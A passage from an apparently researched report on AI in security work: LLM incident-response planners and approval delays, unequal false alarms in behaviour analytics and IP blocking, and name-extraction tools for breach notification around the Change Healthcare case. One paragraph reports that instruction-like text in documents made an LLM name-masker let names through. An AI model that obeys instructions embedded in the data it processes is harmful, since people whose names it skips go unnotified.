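The planner ran its commands fastest in every scenario, but its total time for planning and running them was longer than that of any general model. The general models needed 29 to 90 minutes to plan. The five-server study reports 15.1% shorter execution, excluding planning, the LLM's computing time and testing in the copy.

Such planners also choose which machine to repair first. In the larger study, each action's penalty is its duration multiplied by the number of machines not yet repaired. If one machine takes 10 minutes to repair and another takes 60, repairing the quick one first gives a total penalty of 2 × 10 + 60 = 80, and the reverse order gives 2 × 60 + 10 = 130. The planner therefore tends to start with quick repairs, even if the slow machine holds a hospital's patient records. The five-server planner can give important machines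 more weight, but someone has to choose the weights.

Success meant that the planner reached all six "yes" entries and that its commands passed the checks in the copy. The planner could meet both conditions without finding every way in. In the novice attack, the LLM identified on average about 60% of the attacker's steps, even after replaying its guess in the copy and correcting it once. The LLM in the five-server study had trouble recognising how attackers gain higher privileges, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 58%. A planner that misses this step could leave the intruder with an administrator account.

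### SENTINEL-RL and the fixed menu

An LLM can propose any action it can describe, including a useless one. Older research on automated response avoided this by training software in a simulator to choose from a short list of actions. On two simulated incidents, the 2025 planner did about as well as one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without the 10 to 20 minutes of training that PPO needed for each incident.

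Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, combine the two approaches. They argue that a map of thousands of machines does not fit into an LLM's prompt, and that free-form text is a poor way to trigger something as disruptive as isolating a computer. Their system works as follows:

1. A rule raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 sign-ins within ten seconds.
2. A neural network condenses the machine's surroundings, up to two connections away, into 64 numbers.
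3. A policy trained with PPO picks one of five actions. It can query endpoint records, query the directory, check threat intelligence, examine the firewall, or stop and give a verdict. It cannot give a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.
4. One LLM explains the recommendation, and another checks that the evidence supports it.
5. An analyst approves or rejects the recommendation.

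The policy can only pick actions from the menu, which stops it from inventing one. It can still pick the wrong action, and the designers may have left out the right one. A short menu therefore suits containment, which involves a few standard steps, better than eviction, where the right step may depend on where the intruder hid.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues introduce the policy as a way to choose containment actions, but the five actions it can choose are all investigative. They do not explain how the system chooses a specific containment step after reaching a verdict, and they did not test whether it recommends the right one.

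They tested detection instead, using recorded traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory that includes a staged attack. On the last eight days of data, the system had a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%. They write that it has the best F1 score among comparable detectors, but their table lists 0.89 for it and 0.92 for an earlier system, LMDetect.

The approval rules are also inconsistent. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the network, while another lets the system take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, once the second LLM agrees. An organisation would need to decide which rule applies before giving the system any permissions.

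### What a live network would add

None of these studies tested its system on a live network during a real intrusion. The Los Alamos traffic is real, but it was recorded, so it does not change in response to the software's blocking decisions. In the 33-component study, a machine the planner has repaired stays clean, whereas a real intruder could return through a machine the planner missed. The copied networks were also far smaller than most companies' networks and had no employees who needed the servers during the repair.

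Copying the network is another obstacle. A company that keeps its systems in the cloud can copy snapshots of them, but one with old factory equipment may have no snapshots to copy. A command that works on an inaccurate copy could still fail on the real machine.

The February agent could also stop too early, because it finishes when the LLM predicts that all six entries are "yes". Those predictions were least accurate for hardening and restoration, the last two stages, although the F1 scores were still about 0.95. If the agent stops before recovery is complete, the team may reconnect a server that the intruder can still enter.

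It is also unclear how much of a real recovery is spent choosing the next step. Gao and colleagues cite an IBM report in which more than 60% of organisations took over 100 days to recover. Much of that time probably goes on rebuilding machines, waiting for suppliers and checking data, which a shorter list of actions might barely speed up. Hammar and colleagues call for trials in which security staff use the planner in their work. A team could first have the planner write plans during real incidents, without carrying them out, and compare them with what the responders did.

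### The time that approval takes

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that ends with human approval, but their breakdown includes only the software's steps, not the analyst's time. About 2.3 of those seconds were mostly spent waiting for the test to deliver enough sign-ins to trigger the alert. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email. If approving a recommendation took as long, the cycle would last nearly three minutes, and the software would account for about 4% of it.

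Approval would add more time to a full recovery. The planner in the 33-component study typically takes six actions per machine, so four compromised machines would need about 24 approvals. At three minutes each, the approvals would take about 72 minutes, compared with less than two and a half minutes to run the commands in the slowest scenario. At night, the first approval might take hours.

Waiting for approval can also change which plan is best. Suppose one plan has five actions and takes 210 minutes, and another has three and takes 230. If each approval takes 15 minutes, the totals become 285 and 275 minutes. A planner that ignores approval time would choose the slower plan, so its time estimate for each action should include approval.

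These planners choose a new action after every step, so an analyst who approved the whole plan at once would save time but would be approving steps that the planner might later replace. Asking for approval only when the plan changes would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the analyst can see what changed and why.

Delays do less harm during eviction and recovery than during containment, provided containment is complete. A team could therefore approve eviction steps one at a time while it is still unsure how far the intruder got, and later give a single approval for restoring files from backups it has checked.

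## Who is wrongly flagged or blocked

Most of the error rates in the earlier cases are averages over everyone a tool monitors, and an average can be low even when a large share of the false alarms fall on a small group of people. This can happen in behaviour analytics and when websites block internet addresses that thousands of people share.

### How behaviour becomes a risk score

Behaviour analytics adds up the ways a person's activity departs from their own baseline, or from the habits of a peer group such as their department, to give a risk score. Suppose it adds 20 points for an unusual hour and 30 for a large download, and raises an alert at 50. An accountant who downloads the quarterly files at ten in the morning scores 30. A colleague who downloads the same files on the night shift scores 50 if the rest of the department works days, and an analyst investigates the colleague's activity.

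A personal baseline would help someone who always works nights, because the software would learn that two in the morning is normal. It works less well for people on rotating shifts, whose hours change every few weeks. Travellers sign in from addresses they haven't used before. New staff have no baseline, and they open almost everything for the first time. Screen readers read other programs' windows, and dictation programs enter text faster than anyone types, so some tools may wrongly flag them as spyware or automated scripts.

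According to *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020), mainstream behaviour may reflect the identity of the majority, so software that flags departures from it can flag minorities much more often. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, describes this as a particular difficulty for anomaly detection, since members of minorities can also be statistical outliers.

### Google's way around unusual jobs

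Choosing a suitable comparison can reduce the problem. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. Insiders here include employees who abuse their access and those whose accounts someone else has taken over. The system scores each access to a document, database table or internal website. One neural network summarises the person, mainly through the colleagues they share meetings, code reviews, managers and a cost centre with. Another summarises the people who usually open the resource. The score is high when the two summaries do not match.

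The researchers prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access and context together) ÷ (P(access) × P(context))

The context is the information about the person, and an access with a low lift is suspicious. Suppose payroll tables account for 0.1% of all accesses in a company, but 10% of accesses by people who have the same colleagues as a payroll auditor. The lift is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100, so the auditor gets a low suspicion score even if the company has only one payroll auditor. An unusual job does not raise the score unless the person also opens something unexpected for that job.

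Facade also ignores the time of an access, so working at night cannot raise anyone's score. The drawback is that an intruder who uses a stolen account at 2 a.m. doesn't get a higher score for the unusual hour.

Some people may still be at a disadvantage. A contractor who attends few meetings and reviews no code leaves a thin record, which probably makes the summary less reliable. Facade also discards suspicious accesses when several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, since those people probably share a business reason. This cannot help someone whose job nobody else does.

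Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade with 15 volunteers who looked for sensitive information outside their normal work. If analysts had audited ten people a day, they would have found three or four of the 15. Ten audits a day is few for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but it adds up to about 3,650 a year, nearly all of innocent people. A person's score also tended to stay high from one day to the next, so the researchers excluded anyone whom analysts had audited in the previous week. This improved detection and would also keep analysts from auditing the same innocent person every day.

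### A quarter of the false alarms

In a hypothetical company of 10,000 staff, 500 work nights. Each month its security software wrongly flags 5% of the night staff and 0.8% of everyone else. That makes 25 false alarms among the 500 and 76 among the other 9,500. Night staff are 5% of the workforce but account for about a quarter of the false alarms. The company's overall false-positive rate, about 1%, does not show this difference.

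If each month's errors were independent, the software would wrongly flag about 46% of night workers at least once a year, compared with 9% of their colleagues. In practice, the same habits would probably trigger the software repeatedly, so it would wrongly flag fewer people, but each of them more often.

Suppose also that attackers compromise one account in 500 each month in both groups, and that the software catches 80% of them. Then only about 3% of alerts about night staff point to a compromised account, compared with 17% for day staff. Analysts who learn that alerts about night staff are almost always false may stop checking them carefully, so night workers whose accounts are compromised lose protection too.

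There are several ways to define a fair detector:

- Statistical parity means that the software flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates mean that innocent people in each group have the same chance of a false alarm, and that the software catches the same share of real attacks in each group.
- Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

In this company, equal error rates would also produce equal precision, because attacks are equally common in both groups. If attackers compromised night accounts twice as often, a false-positive rate of 0.8% and recall of 80% for everyone would give a precision of 29% for night staff and 17% for day staff. The software could equalise precision at 17% by flagging 1.6% of innocent night workers, twice the rate for day workers. Equal error rates seem the better standard when people might lose access to their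 accounts, because an innocent person's risk should not depend on how often attackers target that person's colleagues.

### What a correction costs

The simplest correction is to change the score at which the software raises an alert. The effect on detection depends on how much the scores of harmless and compromised accounts overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

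| Option | False alarms, night staff | False alarms, day staff | Recall, night staff | Recall, day staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 25 | 76 | 80% | 80% |
| Raise the night threshold to match the day rate | 4 | 76 | 53% | 80% |
| Lower the day threshold to match the night rate | 25 | 475 | 80% | 95% |

Neither change makes both error rates equal for day and night staff. Raising the night threshold means 21 fewer innocent people are flagged each month, but the software misses more attacks on night staff, about one more every four months if one night account is compromised each month. Lowering the day threshold equalises the false-positive rates but does not help night workers.

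The first correction avoids about 78 false alarms for each additional missed attack, so it saves money if a missed attack costs less than 78 times as much as a false alarm. In the earlier example of isolating a laptop, a missed attack cost 100 times as much. An employer using those figures would therefore save money by skipping the correction and leaving the night staff with more false alarms, unless it also counted the harm to those staff.

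Improving the detector can work better than the crude correction of raising the threshold, which caused the 27-point drop in the table. If the software compared night workers with one another, activity at two in the morning would no longer look unusual, and the threshold could stay low enough to catch most attacks. *Fair Outlier Detection* presents a method that treats groups much more equally and loses only a little detection quality on real-world datasets.

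*FairOD* (2020), which proposes another fair detector, includes treatment parity among its aims, meaning that the software does not treat groups differently when it makes a decision. A separate peer group for night workers breaks that rule, though few of them would object. A peer group for screen reader users would require the employer to record who they are, and in many offices it would have two or three members, too few to establish what is normal. For these users, it would be better to stop scoring the signals that the software misreads.

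*FairOD* also aims for group fidelity, which means flagging the people in each group who are most likely to be a real risk. Otherwise, software could reach statistical parity by flagging a few day workers at random.

### No published audit

No published audit appears to compare a behaviour analytics product's error rates between groups of employees. Google comes closest. Kantchelian and colleagues report checking that "certain categories of employees are not over-represented" in Facade's final results. They share the method inside the company but do not publish the categories or the figures. The check resembles statistical parity, which can hold even if flags are correct much more often in one group than in another.

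Proroković, Persson and Snoek (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, examined software that assigned risk scores to more than 250,000 Dutch students from 2012 to 2023. They had no data on demographic groups, yet their tool still highlighted known disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students. An employer auditing its security alerts would have an easier start, because it already knows its employees' shifts, locations and start dates. It could match these with the alerts that analysts closed as false and count the false alarms per person in each group.

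Academic research mostly relies on the CERT insider-threat data, which simulates the logs of a large organisation. Researchers cannot use it to learn which real employees a detector treats unfairly. Glasser and Lindauer, who made the data, write in *Bridging the Gap* that they had no comparable real data, so their choices for the simulation's settings were "largely ad hoc". They say research teams therefore could not use the data to confirm theories about how harmless and malicious users behave. A gap in false alarms between simulated night and day workers would mainly reflect the settings Glasser and Lindauer chose.

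Some of the simulation's design choices make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. In one scripted attack, an employee logs in after hours, uses removable drives and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In another, an employee browses job sites before stealing data. Simulated employees also become less punctual when their job satisfaction falls, but a real employee may be late because of a sick child.

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset and found that nearly half relied on a version with 70 insiders among 1,000 users. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version, which has five among 4,000. If a detector had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 86% of the users it flagged in the first version would be insiders, compared with 9% in the second, solely because insiders are rarer there. Five insiders are also far too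 few to compare recall between groups. Several studies used the simulated personality traits to adjust users' anomaly scores, so a user's temperament could make them look more suspicious.

### When the score describes the person

The CERT data can still show how a detector might confuse who a person is with what they did. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, audited detectors that read a text record of each user's day. An LLM trained on the days of harmless users predicts the text, and the day's score rises as the predictions get worse. A high score can mean that the day was unusual for that user, that the user differs from the people in the training data, or that some fields are hard to predict.

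The text included the user's activity and a profile with calendar, organisational and simulated personality fields. When the score covered all of the text, it ranked an insider's days of misconduct above the same insider's normal days 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it covered only the activity, the figure rose to 85%. The profile still influenced this second score, because the model used it to predict the activity. Attaching another user's profile to a day raised the score for the same actions.

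The usual evaluation would barely reveal this, because it compares days of misconduct with normal days from the whole workforce, and in 99.5% of those comparisons the two days belong to different users. An analyst reviewing one person's alerts needs to know which of that person's days were unusual.

Angdembay also tested the common practice of explaining such alerts by naming the model's internal features that are most active on days of misconduct. In one analysis, the five selected features were active on only 14 of 73 misconduct days in the test set, and all 14 came from two users. Much of the selection changed when the comparison group changed. An employee who asked why the software flagged them might therefore be told how they differ from other people, as if that explained what they did.

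### Blocking a shared address

Blocking an attacker's internet address is one of the quickest ways to contain an attack. In the clerk's case, the team might block the foreign address the intruder signed in from. If that address belonged to a mobile network, the block could also shut out many of the network's other customers.

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address. Customers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

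In October 2025, two Cloudflare researchers, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied how websites treat such addresses.

1. They collected examples of known types. Traces from more than 9,000 measurement devices revealed connections that passed through a provider's translation equipment, and some providers' address records contained terms such as "cgnat". Public directories and the researchers' own subscriptions supplied addresses of VPNs and proxies, services that relay a user's traffic through another address. The collection had more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 addresses without large-scale sharing.
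2. They described each address, and the block of 256 addresses around it, by the variety of devices, the connection patterns and the range of websites visited.
3. They trained a classifier on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest, with no block in both sets. It was right 98% of the time.
4. They ran it on Cloudflare's traffic and compared how the company's software and its customers treated the different addresses.

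Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from CGNAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though Cloudflare's own model rated a similar share of requests from each group as coming from bots. The median share was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was 7% for CGNAT addresses and 13.1% for the others, some of which carried only bot traffic.

These figures measure automated traffic, not attacks. Some bots are harmless, and people carry out some attacks by hand. A shared address also sends more requests, so the same proportion of bots can produce more bot requests. Still, the figures provide no evidence that a typical request from a shared address is more dangerous.

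The limits themselves probably explain most of the difference. Suppose a website allows each IP address 100 requests a minute. A family that makes 15 stays well under the limit. If 50 customers share an address and each makes five requests in a minute, the address sends 250, and the site rejects most of them. A bot that sends 90 requests a minute from an ordinary address gets through. An earlier Cloudflare post gives the example of neighbours in an apartment building who visit the same site through one IP address and together look like a bot.

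### Which regions lose

Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago. Giotsas and Fayed found the most users per address in large parts of Africa and South Asia, and the fewest in Australia, Canada, Europe and the United States. Much of Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT, and African providers also put more customers behind each shared address. A per-address request limit therefore allows each of those customers fewer requests. The study does not report how often websites limited addresses in each country, so the regional harm is a strong inference from where sharing is most common.

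Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, confirmed the scale of sharing with a different method and another large network's logs. The combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly every day, while one household's traffic is irregular. Hsu and colleagues found the smooth pattern in 1% to 3% of active addresses, which carried 25% to 54% of IPv4 traffic, depending on the country. The share rose steadily between January 2024 and October 2025. IPv6, the newer system, has enough addresses to make sharing unnecessary, but only 55% of the top providers with heavily shared IPv4 addresses offered it.

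### Treating shared addresses differently

The remedy is to identify shared addresses and stop treating each one as a single person. A website can count requests per device or signed-in account, set a higher limit for shared addresses, or ask visitors to pass a check before blocking them. Cloudflare says it is using its classifier to adjust its own products and is working with customers on their settings. A technical proposal from May 2026 would let providers report their shared addresses, though Hsu and colleagues are not certain it will be adopted.

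Completely blocking an address shared by many people is hard to justify even when an attack is certain. Suppose an hour's block prevents $50 of damage and costs each innocent user $1. Blocking a household of three is worthwhile, but blocking 1,000 customers costs about $1,000, whether or not one of them is an attacker.

Defenders can reply that attackers will exploit any exemption. In the example, raising the shared address's limit to 1,000 requests a minute would let an attacker behind it send another 750, compared with fewer than 100 from an ordinary address. Cloudflare's figures show no sign that bots already concentrate behind CGNAT, but websites were limiting those addresses heavily at the time, so a looser policy might attract more bots.

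It also matters how easily an attacker can get an exempt address. Anyone can subscribe to a VPN in minutes, whereas using a provider's CGNAT address requires a connection from that provider or control of a customer's device. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) describe VPNs and proxies as often abused and argue that CGNAT users "shouldn't be punished" for something they did not choose. However, most of the Cloudflare classifier's errors were VPN and proxy addresses mistaken for CGNAT, so a lenient rule for CGNAT would also cover some addresses that attackers can easily rent. Hsu and colleagues found that 14% of heavily shared traffic came from cloud providers, largely through proxy services.

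The objection is a good reason to reject a blanket exemption, but not to set one limit for every address. A website can limit the activity that distinguishes an attacker, such as failed sign-ins. The 50 customers in the example might mistype two passwords a minute between them, while a password-guessing program makes hundreds of attempts. A limit of 20 failed sign-ins a minute would slow the program considerably and leave the customers free to browse. Those trying to sign in during the attack might have to wait, but that is a much smaller harm than losing access to the site.

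### What security staff think about bias

The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed showed little interest in bias. The researchers defined it for them as systematic errors that may lead to unfair decisions and priorities, but the participants mostly judged it by whether it would make them miss attacks. One engineer worried that a model might favour common threats over rare, sophisticated ones. Many dismissed the risk, and one security chief said that a technical system is not biased unless someone builds the bias in.

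They had nevertheless seen LLM phishing checks flag emails as malicious because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. Such errors affect customers, suppliers and colleagues who write in a second language. The majority preferred LLMs that err towards false alarms, which would wrongly flag more of these people's emails.

In a 2025 survey of 58 security professionals, Boughton and Reid's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* found that nearly half raised ethical issues, including privacy and false positives caused by biased training data. One said of a tool, "We have no way to audit what data it learned from". Another recalled that a tool had flagged a VIP for phishing and "caused chaos". A senior person's complaint probably reaches the security chief that day, but a night worker's may get no further than the help desk, so teams can easily underestimate how often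 ordinary staff have the same problem.

The engineer who worried about rare threats felt unable to act because the company that provided the model controlled the training data. But a security team usually controls the thresholds, the peer groups, and whether an alert locks an account or only requires a second proof of identity.

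## Finding and telling the people whose data was taken

Software can also help a company find the customers whose records an intruder copied. Its omissions are hard to notice, because a person it misses gets no letter and doesn't know to complain. If it misses 2% of 1,000,000 affected people, 20,000 are not told.

### From stolen files to letters

Suppose the intruder in the clerk's case copied 40,000 files before the team disconnected the file server. Breach scoping would then take five steps.

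1. The team lists the stolen files. Server and network logs may show which files left the company. If the logs are incomplete, the safe assumption is that the intruder took everything the stolen accounts could open.
2. Software extracts names and identifiers, such as account numbers and dates of birth. This is easy for a spreadsheet with a column of customer names. Emails, scanned letters and notes need a tool that recognises names in running text.
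3. The team merges records of the same person. "Catherine Lee" in one file and "Cathy Lee" in another may be one customer, so software compares names, birth dates and account numbers. A loose rule can merge a mother with her daughter, and one of them gets no letter. A strict rule sends some people two letters, which is a much cheaper mistake.
4. The team finds an address for each person, often by looking up the name in current customer records.
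5. The company sends the notices, which tell each person what kinds of information the intruder took.

Anyone missed at one step is also missed at the later ones, so if 1% of the remaining people are lost at each of the first four steps, about 39,000 in a million get no letter.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims for US hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024, an intruder signed in with stolen credentials, copied data for four days and then encrypted the company's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. That year, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received reports of 663 large health data breaches affecting about 243 million people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. Change's breach accounted for about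 79% of the people affected.

The dates below come from HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, UnitedHealth Group's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack* and Change Healthcare's public notice.

| Date | Days since the ransomware | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | 15 | Change confirmed that the intruder had taken data |
| 13 March 2024 | 21 | Change obtained a copy of the stolen files that was safe to open |
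| 20 June 2024 | 120 | Change began telling the customers whose patients or members were affected |
| 19 July 2024 | 149 | Change reported the breach to HHS and gave the number affected as 500, a placeholder |
| 29 July 2024 | 159 | Change began posting letters to individuals |
| 22 October 2024 | 244 | Change had sent about 100 million notices |
| 24 January 2025 | 338 | Change had sent about 130 million notices and estimated that 190 million people were affected |
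| 31 July 2025 | 526 | Change put the total at 192.7 million |

UnitedHealth Group explained why this took so long in *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, its written answers to the US Senate. It had to unpack many layers of compressed files, which required a lot of computing power, and it used teams of internal and outside experts. The case is good evidence of how large the job can be, but not of how accurate extraction software is, because the company did not describe how the teams extracted the names.

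The attackers had encrypted Change Healthcare's customer database, which made it hard to know whom to notify, according to Government Technology's *CEO* (2024). McKeon (2025) reports in *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million* that Change could not merge all the duplicate records because files spelled people's names differently. The total of 192.7 million therefore probably counts some people twice. Change mailed letters only where it had a sufficient address, and it could not find one for every affected patient in New Hampshire, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

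Iowa sued the companies in March 2026. The Iowa Attorney General's *Petition* alleges that more than 100 data scientists were working on the review around the clock, yet letters were still going out in October 2025. It also alleges that the companies had held affected people's email addresses since March 2024 and could have emailed them then. This is a strong point because email addresses have a fixed format, so a simple search finds nearly all of them. However, an early email could not have told people exactly what the intruder took, and scammers posing as hospitals were already contacting patients.

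Before the review was finished, UnitedHealth offered two years of free credit monitoring to anyone who was concerned. But many patients had probably never heard of Change and had no reason to ask.

Long delays are common after much smaller breaches. In 2025, notices most often arrived 91 to 180 days after the breach, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit.

### Whose names the tools miss

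Companies already use software to find and mask names in documents. An extraction tool for breach scoping also has to find names, so studies of masking tools are the closest evidence of whom it would miss.

An early study, *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), tested how well Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, and commercial tools from Amazon and Google detect names. It put thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer service chats, and counted a name as associated with a group if more than 75% of people with that name identified with the group. The table gives the share of names each tool missed.

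| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names, Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| First names, White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Full names in Congress, Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full names in Congress, White or other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

The researchers matched the two groups of first names for how common they were, so rarity does not explain Google's large gap. Rarity may explain other gaps, such as the one in New York birth records, where Google's tool missed 56.3% of first names associated with Black children and 29.2% of those associated with White children. In a separate set of names matched for frequency, it missed about 18% of both groups. All three tools did better on full names, which most breach records contain.

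LLMs have since changed how such tools work. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 LLMs on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a mineral or something else. Their example is Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that a model could confuse with Albania. The models' recall was 20% to 40% lower on these names than on the most popular US first names. Newer models generally did better, but even the strongest could miss up to 20% of these names.

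Pham and colleagues wrote sentences in which the name could refer to a person or a thing, so the models would probably miss fewer names in ordinary documents. They also sorted the names by spelling rather than by ethnic group. The models probably miss people more often when their names are unusual in the United States, but the study does not measure how much more often.

They also found that text that looks like an instruction, such as a request to keep a certain word unchanged, can make a model ignore a name. In Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations with its chatbot, such text made the model up to four times as likely to let an unusual name through. Stolen office email is full of instructions, and a model extracting names from it could follow one by mistake.

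Three studies from 2026 give rates for newer tools:

- *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) trained models on 1,000 hospital records. Most of them found 93% to 99% of the identifiers in British, Australian and Canadian versions of such records. The differences between the three countries were at most 3 percentage points for any model.
- *REDACT* (2026) tested models on 51 types of personal information in 25 languages. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of only 0.636.
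- *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools that remove names from criminal case files so that prosecutors can decide on charges without clues to race. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, and another OpenAI tool, running on GPT-5.4, did so in 22.8%. The researchers were comparing them with their own tool, which did better.

The last two figures are shares of cases, not of names. If every case contained ten names and the errors were independent, they would mean that about 10% and 2.6% of names were missed.

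If the tool misses a person's name in one file, it may still find it in another. If the name is in three files and the tool misses each mention 10% of the time, independently, it misses the person entirely only one time in a thousand. But a model that mistakes the surname Albanir for a country will probably do so in every file. Repeated mentions therefore improve the chance of finding people with familiar names more than people with unusual ones.

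### Estimating the miss rate

A company cannot see from a tool's output whom the tool missed, but it can estimate the number from a sample, as a security team could for phishing reports that an agent has closed:

1. It draws files at random from the stolen set, including files in which the tool found nobody.
2. Reviewers list every person in those files without seeing the tool's list.
3. The miss rate is the number of people whom only the reviewers found, divided by the number the reviewers found in total.

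If the reviewers find 2,000 people and the tool missed 40 of them, the estimated miss rate is 2%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 2.7%, or 14,000 to 27,000 people in a million. The range is wider if the missed people come from only a few files.

Checking with a second tool takes less work but is less reliable. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), an LLM and human reviewers rechecked tutoring transcripts that Presidio had already processed and found 159 names it had missed. Such a count is a minimum, since two tools can miss the same name. The company should also draw a new sample after it improves the tool. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* used one sample both to find faults and to measure the result, and warns that its error rate may therefore be too low.

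The company should then calculate the miss rate for each group. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people in the sample have names associated with one minority, and the tool missed eight of them and 32 of the other 1,900. The miss rate is 8% for the minority and 1.7% for everyone else. The minority makes up 5% of the people affected but 20% of those the tool missed. At the same rates, if a million people were affected, the tool would miss 20,000, of whom 4,000 would be from the minority.

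Eight misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 4% to 15%. Finding 2,000 people from that minority by random sampling would mean reviewing files on about 40,000 people. It would be quicker to insert test names from each group into copies of the company's own documents, as Mansfield and colleagues did with chat sentences. This would also avoid guessing the ethnicity of real customers.

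Once the company knows where the tool fails, it can search the stolen files for every name on its customer list. An exact search finds Albanir as easily as Williams, unless someone misspelled the name. The company can also choose a tool that finds more identifiers but flags more text by mistake. On the British records in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, a large Llama model found 98% of identifiers, and 75% of what it flagged was correct. A smaller one found 96%, and 98% of what it flagged was correct. If those rates applied to a million people, the large model would find 20,000 more of them and add about 307,000 false entries, or about 15 for each extra person found. If each unnecessary letter cost a dollar, the company would spend about $15 to reach each person who would otherwise not know.

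### The deadlines

Several laws set deadlines, which are counted from different moments. The table covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law; NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services; the disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

| Law | Whom the organisation must tell | Deadline | The clock starts when the organisation |
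|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people | Becomes aware of the breach |
| NIS2 | The national authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, one more month for a final one | Becomes aware of a significant incident |
| SEC rule | Investors | Four business days | Decides that the incident is material |
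| HIPAA | The people affected, HHS and sometimes the media | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days | Discovers the breach |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

The shortest deadlines are for notifying authorities and investors, who need only an outline of what happened. UnitedHealth informed investors the day after it detected the ransomware, but the first letters to patients went out more than five months later. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because a company can describe an attack before it knows whose records the attacker took.

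HIPAA's 60-day limit for notifying patients would have ended on 21 April 2024 if counted from the day Change detected the ransomware. But HHS said the period for hospitals and other customers would not start until Change or UnitedHealth had given them the information they needed. This was fair to a hospital that could not yet tell which of its patients were affected, but it left those patients without a fixed date by which they had to be told. Change had its own duty to notify its customers within 60 days, and under HHS guidance a company in its position should not delay that first notice to collect details about individuals. HHS opened an investigation into whether Change and UnitedHealth had complied with HIPAA.

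Both HIPAA and the GDPR allow an organisation to report an estimate and correct it later, much as Hugging Face published its findings in stages. A rough count from extraction software can support the first report, and the company can write at once to the people the software has clearly identified while reviewers check the rest.

### What a notice must contain

Under HIPAA, a letter must briefly describe the breach and the types of information involved, suggest how people can protect themselves, explain what the organisation is doing about it and give contact details. The GDPR requires a similar account in plain language, including the likely consequences. Neither list includes how the organisation identified the recipients, so the notice need not say that AI identified them. The EU separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

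Many notices are vague even about the attack. Among the 2025 letters that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could examine, only 17% mentioned a specific attack method.

Knowing that software was used to find the names matters less to people who receive a letter than to people who don't, because those who hear nothing may assume their data wasn't taken. A public notice could say that the company used software to search the files and estimates that the software missed about 2% of the people in them. Lawyers might object that the figure would help anyone suing the company, but it would also help customers decide whether to check their accounts.

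HIPAA requires a public notice when an organisation lacks usable contact details for ten or more people. The organisation must post the notice on its website for 90 days or publish it in major media, and provide a free telephone line where people can ask whether the breach may include their information. The line helps only if staff can search for the caller. UnitedHealth Group warned that its agents could not give details about any individual's data during the review. Even after a review, staff who look up a caller in the resulting list will repeat the tool's mistakes, so they should also search the stolen files for the caller's name.

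Change's support line closed on 26 August 2025, which was also the last day to sign up for free credit monitoring, according to McKeon. If Iowa is right that letters were still going out in October, some recipients may have learned of the offer too late to use it.

### The Medicare portal breach

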